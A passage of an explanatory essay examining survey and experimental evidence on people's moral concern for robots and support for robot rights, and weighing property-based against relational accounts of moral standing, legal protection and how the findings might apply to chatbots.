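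All 25 students heard about the disposal, so the experiment cannot show what difference the news made. An objection to scrapping a robot also does not necessarily express moral concern for it. Kahn and colleagues made this point about an earlier study in which researchers asked children whether it was all right to throw an Aibo in the garbage. Someone might also object to throwing away an expensive computer, simply because it would be wasteful. In their own interviews, Kahn and colleagues described an Earth with no humans left, only robots like Robovie, where visiting aliens crush Robovie and recycle the material. Recycling makes waste a less likely objection, but 79% of the children still said this was not all right.

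## From measured concern to robot rights

Nomura is not known to have published a survey, in Japanese or English, that directly asked people whether robots should have rights. Researchers elsewhere have asked this, and their respondents rejected most rights for robots but favoured protecting them from cruelty. Drawing conclusions about robots' moral standing from such answers, or from scores for moral concern, requires a philosophical premise that no survey can supply.

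### Scales of moral concern

The 2019 scale from *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots* combines beliefs about whether a robot has moral standing, deserves care and deserves protection. Someone can hold one without the others. For example, a museum curator may think a rare old robot deserves protection without believing that anyone could wrong it.

Nomura, Kanda and Yamada report that responses from 200 people online supported the scale's concurrent validity (agreement with related measures taken at the same time) and its predictive validity. For predictive validity, they tested whether the scale predicted people's intentions to behave helpfully, which people do not always act on.

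George Mason University keeps a catalogue of questionnaires used in human-robot interaction, with expert reviews. HRI Scale Database's *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots (MCRS)* lists the 2019 paper as meeting 5 of 13 good-practice criteria, or 38%. The paper explains where the items came from and reports reliability and validity. It reports a factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer similarly, and explains how the researchers chose the number of groups. It does not list the final items or show how strongly each belongs to its group, and the reviewers found no definition of what the scale measures.

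A two-page paper has little room for such details, so the rating may reflect the reporting more than the scale. The missing items still matter, because readers cannot check whether the scale includes, for example, an item about vandalism, which might measure respect for property. The reviewers also did not credit the paper with ten respondents for every item in the first draft of the scale. The paper had 200 respondents, so either the draft had more than 20 items or the paper described it too thinly for the reviewers to tell.

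Two other scales are better documented. Banks and Bowman define moral patiency as "the extent to which robots warrant moral consideration", according to HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024). Their 18 items include "This robot should be treated as an equal" and "This robot should have advocates for equal rights." These are strong claims, and the woman who objected to the kick in the shop could easily disagree with both. In 2024, Mays, Cummings and Katz published a scale that covers robots' rights and responsibilities. According to HRI Scale Database's *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale* (2025), they listed the final items and tested the factor structure again, neither of which the 2019 paper did.

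Yamada and Kanda have continued the work without Nomura. In 2025, they and Arimitsu published the Moral Concern for Robot Scale (MCRS), based on three studies of 500 people. The 2019 paper used the same abbreviation, so a citation of "MCRS" may refer to either scale. The new scale has three factors, so two people with the same total may be concerned about different things. Scores predicted willingness to help a robot, which is not the same as helping one. In a lecture that September, *Moral Concern for Robot*, Yamada (2025) presented the subject as a way to reconsider psychology.

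### What people say when asked about rights

Nomura has probably not run a survey on robot rights, though the evidence is not conclusive. NII lists 104 outputs from his funded projects up to 2024, and PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, lists 13 of his papers. No title in either list mentions robot rights, but both lists omit the 2018 experiment and the 2019 scale, so they could also be missing another short paper. His closest survey to the topic covered four countries and asked about ethical problems in general.

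*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest direct survey covered here, of 1,270 US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated statements about 11 rights that future robots or AI programs might have, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average was negative for ten of the rights and positive only for the right against cruel treatment and punishment. Participants rejected the rights to life and to hold assets most firmly. The right to sue and be sued averaged −0.83.

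Wording affected the answers. Some statements avoided the word "right", such as "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs", while others used it, such as "Robots should have the right to be paid for their work." For some of the rights, support was higher when the robot or AI was the object of the sentence. A single percentage for "support for robot rights" therefore means little without the wording of the question.

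Participants with more positive attitudes toward robots, measured with an adapted part of NARS, also tended to be more supportive of robot rights. The researchers treat these as attitudes people held before the survey, but participants answered the NARS items at the end, after rating 22 statements about rights and reading a text that the researchers concede was arguably somewhat supportive of robot rights.

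Participants gave ratings before and after reading one of four versions of that text, which took them about a minute and a half. The table shows how much support rose afterwards, in standard deviations.

| Main point of the text | Participants | Rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| Some non-human entities, such as a river in New Zealand, already have legal rights | 306 | 0.44 |
| Legal personhood is not only for humans | 296 | 0.28 |
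| Experts disagree about what legal personhood requires | 286 | 0.14 |
| Women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other people | 382 | 0.13 |

Every participant read a text, so the experiment cannot show how much answers shift when people just rate the statements twice. The gap of about 0.3 between the most and least effective texts is a safer estimate of the effect of the examples of non-human entities.

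Those examples raised support most for entering contracts, suing and being sued, and holding assets. Corporations can do all of these, and people can accept that without thinking a corporation can be wronged in the way an animal can. The participants who changed their minds may have come to see robot rights as a legal convenience. Support for the right against cruelty, which is closer to moral concern, did not change significantly. None of the ten unpopular rights gained enough support to have a positive average rating. A smaller survey of 164 people, chosen to match the US population by gender, age and region, ranked the rights in much the same order.

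De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, asked 439 people to rate 20 rights on a seven-point scale. They surveyed 200 people in the United States in April 2020, then 97 in the European Union and 142 from Asia in May 2021. People tended to answer in the same way about rights connected with a robot's working needs, such as energy and updates. These rights averaged 5.02, while sociopolitical rights, such as voting and owning property, averaged 3.47.

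The right not to be abused was grouped with the rights to energy and updates, while the right not to be "terminated indefinitely" was grouped with the right to vote. De Graaf and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought of abuse as damage to other people's property. If so, support for the right not to be abused is weaker evidence of moral concern than it seems.

The researchers also sorted respondents into three groups by their answers about rights and the reasons for granting them. "Compassion reasons" in the table are mostly about a robot's feelings, such as whether it can experience pain.

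| Group | People | Compassion reasons | Working needs | Sociopolitical rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 99 | 5.96 | 6.21 | 5.31 |
| Middle | 245 | 4.90 | 5.19 | 3.34 |
| Least favourable | 93 | 2.47 | 3.32 | 1.84 |

The groups differ widely partly because the researchers formed them from these answers. The researchers write that about 80% of people agree that robots should have energy and updates and should not be abused. This figure seems to be the combined share of the two more favourable groups (344 of 437, or 79%), not the share who agreed with each right.

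Both surveys suggest that people think differently about hurting a robot and ending its existence. Lima's participants opposed cruelty but rejected a right to life more firmly than almost anything else. This distinction is relevant to *Preliminary Investigation of Moral Expansiveness for Robots*, in which students learned of a robot's disposal. A student who saw nothing wrong with the disposal might still have objected to someone kicking the robot.

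Neither survey provides much evidence about Japan. De Graaf's Asian respondents came mainly from China, South Korea and Singapore, and the researchers excluded people whose English was weak. Americans were overrepresented in the most favourable group and Europeans in the least favourable, but the researchers consider a cultural explanation premature. Ikari and colleagues found greater moral concern in Japan than in the United States, so it is plausible that Japanese support for a right against cruelty is also stronger, but they did not ask about rights.

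A direct comparison would also need careful translation. Nakada (2012) argues in *Autonomous Robots and Ba* that discussions of robots in Japan and the West leave terms such as "autonomy" vague. Lima and colleagues described the machines as "fully autonomous" to some participants, who were slightly more supportive of rights as a result. The phrase could affect answers differently in Japanese if respondents understood it in another way.

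### From concern to moral standing

Suppose a much better survey found that most people feel moral concern for robots. An argument from this finding to moral standing would need at least the following steps:

1. Many people feel moral concern for robots.
2. They feel it for the robot's own sake, and not only for its owner, for onlookers or because of what cruelty does to the person who commits it.
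3. If many people feel such concern for an entity, then its treatment matters morally for its own sake.
4. So the treatment of robots matters morally for its own sake, which means that robots have moral standing.

The studies reasonably support the claim that many people feel concern, at least about cruelty to humanoid robots, but offer much less evidence that they feel it for the robot's own sake. Lima and colleagues took the right against cruelty from Darling, whose argument follows Kant's that people who are cruel to animals may become cruel to each other. Someone could agree to the right for that reason alone. The best evidence of concern for the robot itself may come from the minority of children in the closet study who reasoned morally about the robot, but they had just heard it protest.

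The argument depends most on its third step, which seems too generous. A town might grow so fond of a ventriloquist's dummy that everyone winces when someone drops it, but the dummy would still have no welfare to protect. On a property-based approach, a robot that cannot suffer and has nothing at stake likewise has no basis for rights, however much people care about it. De Graaf and colleagues describe robots as lacking both the capacity to suffer and anything they value, which makes it hard to base rights on what robots are like.

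People's concern could still be evidence that a robot has the relevant properties, but that evidence weakens as designers imitate distress more skilfully. People who wince when a dog yelps are usually responding to real pain, whereas a designer can make a robot yelp when it feels none. In the closet study, Robovie said it was scared while a hidden person controlled it.

The relational approach defends a link between concern and moral standing in another way. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, its best-known advocates, hold that a robot's moral standing depends on its social relations with humans. Inohara (猪ノ原, 2022), in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* ("Recent debates on the moral status of robots"), calls this approach a turning point. Philosophers had first asked whether robots could be responsible for what they do, and later whether people owed them moral consideration. With the relational approach,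 they can pursue the later question without first trying to determine whether a robot is conscious, an effort Inohara describes as unpromising.

This is an advantage, since people have to decide how to treat machines before anyone has a reliable test for consciousness. But under this approach, a majority view in a survey does not establish that robots have moral standing. Gunkel asks both how people can respond to social robots and how they should, as Tachibana (立花, 2023) explains in a talk on the difficulties of granting moral standing through relations. Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins in the encounter with another. A relationalist can therefore say that the children who hit Robovie responded badly, even if every child in the mall did the same. However, this judgment requires a standard for good responses, which counting how people do respond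 cannot provide.

Without such a standard, moral standing would vary in odd ways. If average concern decided it, the same model of robot would matter more in Japan than in the United States, and it would matter less once its owners lost interest in it. The view is more troubling when applied to people, because it would wrongly imply that slaves lacked moral standing in societies where most free people felt little concern for them.

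Henrik Skaug Sætra, a critic of the relational approach, argues that it departs less from human-centred ethics than its advocates suppose. If a robot matters because of how people relate to it, human perceptions and values still determine its moral standing. He also argues that the approach still depends indirectly on a robot's properties, because how people relate to a robot depends partly on what it is like. The mall and video studies fit this second point, since a robot's shape and behaviour seem to affect how people react. A relationalist could accept that properties influence relations and still deny that any single property is necessary for moral standing.

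The public seems to lean toward the property-based approach. De Graaf's respondents found compassion reasons more convincing than reasons such as using language or looking humanlike (4.62 versus 3.73). They were also much more doubtful that robots would ever have feelings than that robots would be able to learn, move and communicate. *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences* reports an experiment on how the features of AIs affect the moral consideration people give them. "Human nature" capacities, such as emotion and warmth, had a stronger effect than "uniquely human" ones, such as intelligence.

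This is awkward for anyone who wants to base robots' standing on public opinion, because much of the public apparently thinks that standing depends on what robots can feel. De Graaf's survey may exaggerate how common this view is, though, because none of the 21 reasons it offered for granting rights was that people had become attached to robots.

### Protection without moral standing

Public concern can matter for law and design even if nobody can wrong a robot. A shop may need to stop customers from kicking its robot because the sight upsets other people, just as a city may protect a tree that residents love. Hardly anyone disputes that people's distress matters, and these protections need no other justification.

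Legal rights do not require moral standing either. Corporations have them because this is useful to people. The European Parliament's debate about "electronic persons", which prompted much of the recent discussion, was in large part about who should answer for damage that robots cause. The final text referred to "a specific legal status" for robots, and a coalition of experts and industry leaders objected to this in an open letter. Such a status could leave a robot with no protection from cruelty, and a robot could be given that protection without being able to own anything.

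Nagashima (長島, 2021), in *ロボットの保護・利用に関する法・倫理・政策* ("Law, ethics and policy on the protection and use of robots"), compares conversational robots with animals under Japan's animal protection law. Japanese law sorts animals into categories and treats each according to its status and characteristics. Nagashima thinks this helps the public recognise what the law protects. He proposes different rules for robots in development, in trials that collect data, and in ordinary use. This would be a practical way to take account of public feeling while leaving the philosophical question open. The comparison is limited because animals can suffer, which is one reason for protecting them.

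Darling's argument for protecting robots needs evidence that cruelty to robots makes people crueller to each other, which opinion surveys cannot provide. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues instead that "viciousness towards robots is real viciousness", whether or not the robot feels anything, but he does not have the same intuition about kindness towards them. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* tested whether people likewise condemn bad treatment of robots more readily than they praise good treatment, and did not confirm that they do. The study examined how people judge character, so Sparrow could still be right that cruelty to a robot is a vice.

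Designers face a related choice about whether to make a robot look more humanlike so that people treat it better. This may not work, since the children in the mall attacked a robot that most of them thought humanlike. If it did work, people might spend sympathy and money on a machine that cannot benefit from either. A good scale could help designers decide by measuring how much concern a design provokes, and using it would not require any view on robots' moral standing.

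### Chatbots

Much of this evidence may not apply to chatbots, because it concerns machines with bodies. De Graaf and colleagues defined robots as physical machines, and 61% of their respondents pictured something humanoid. A right to repairs or recharging has no obvious counterpart for a chatbot, and neither do the kicks in the mall or the torn-off legs in the video experiment. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* cites research in which people felt more empathy for more humanlike robots, but a chatbot has no humanlike shape unless its designers give it one.

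News of a robot's disposal also has no clear equivalent for chatbots. The students in the 2018 experiment had met one particular machine, which was then gone. With a chatbot, the equivalent could be a user deleting a conversation or a company withdrawing a model that millions of people use.

Some findings about robots could also apply to AI programs. Lima and colleagues found no significant difference in support for rights between participants who read about "robots" and those who read about "AI programs". But these participants were rating imagined future machines, and the survey was published in 2020, before chatbots that could hold long, fluent conversations were widely used. The games run by Karpus and colleagues are better evidence, since players in Japan exploited AI programs without bodies less than American players did.

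People can also insult a chatbot, and it can complain, even though it has no body. Robovie protested only briefly about being put in the closet, and most of the children agreed with it. A chatbot can argue its case for as long as the user keeps reading, so it might arouse more concern than a robot that stumbles when someone kicks it. That concern would not show whether the chatbot had grounds for complaint.
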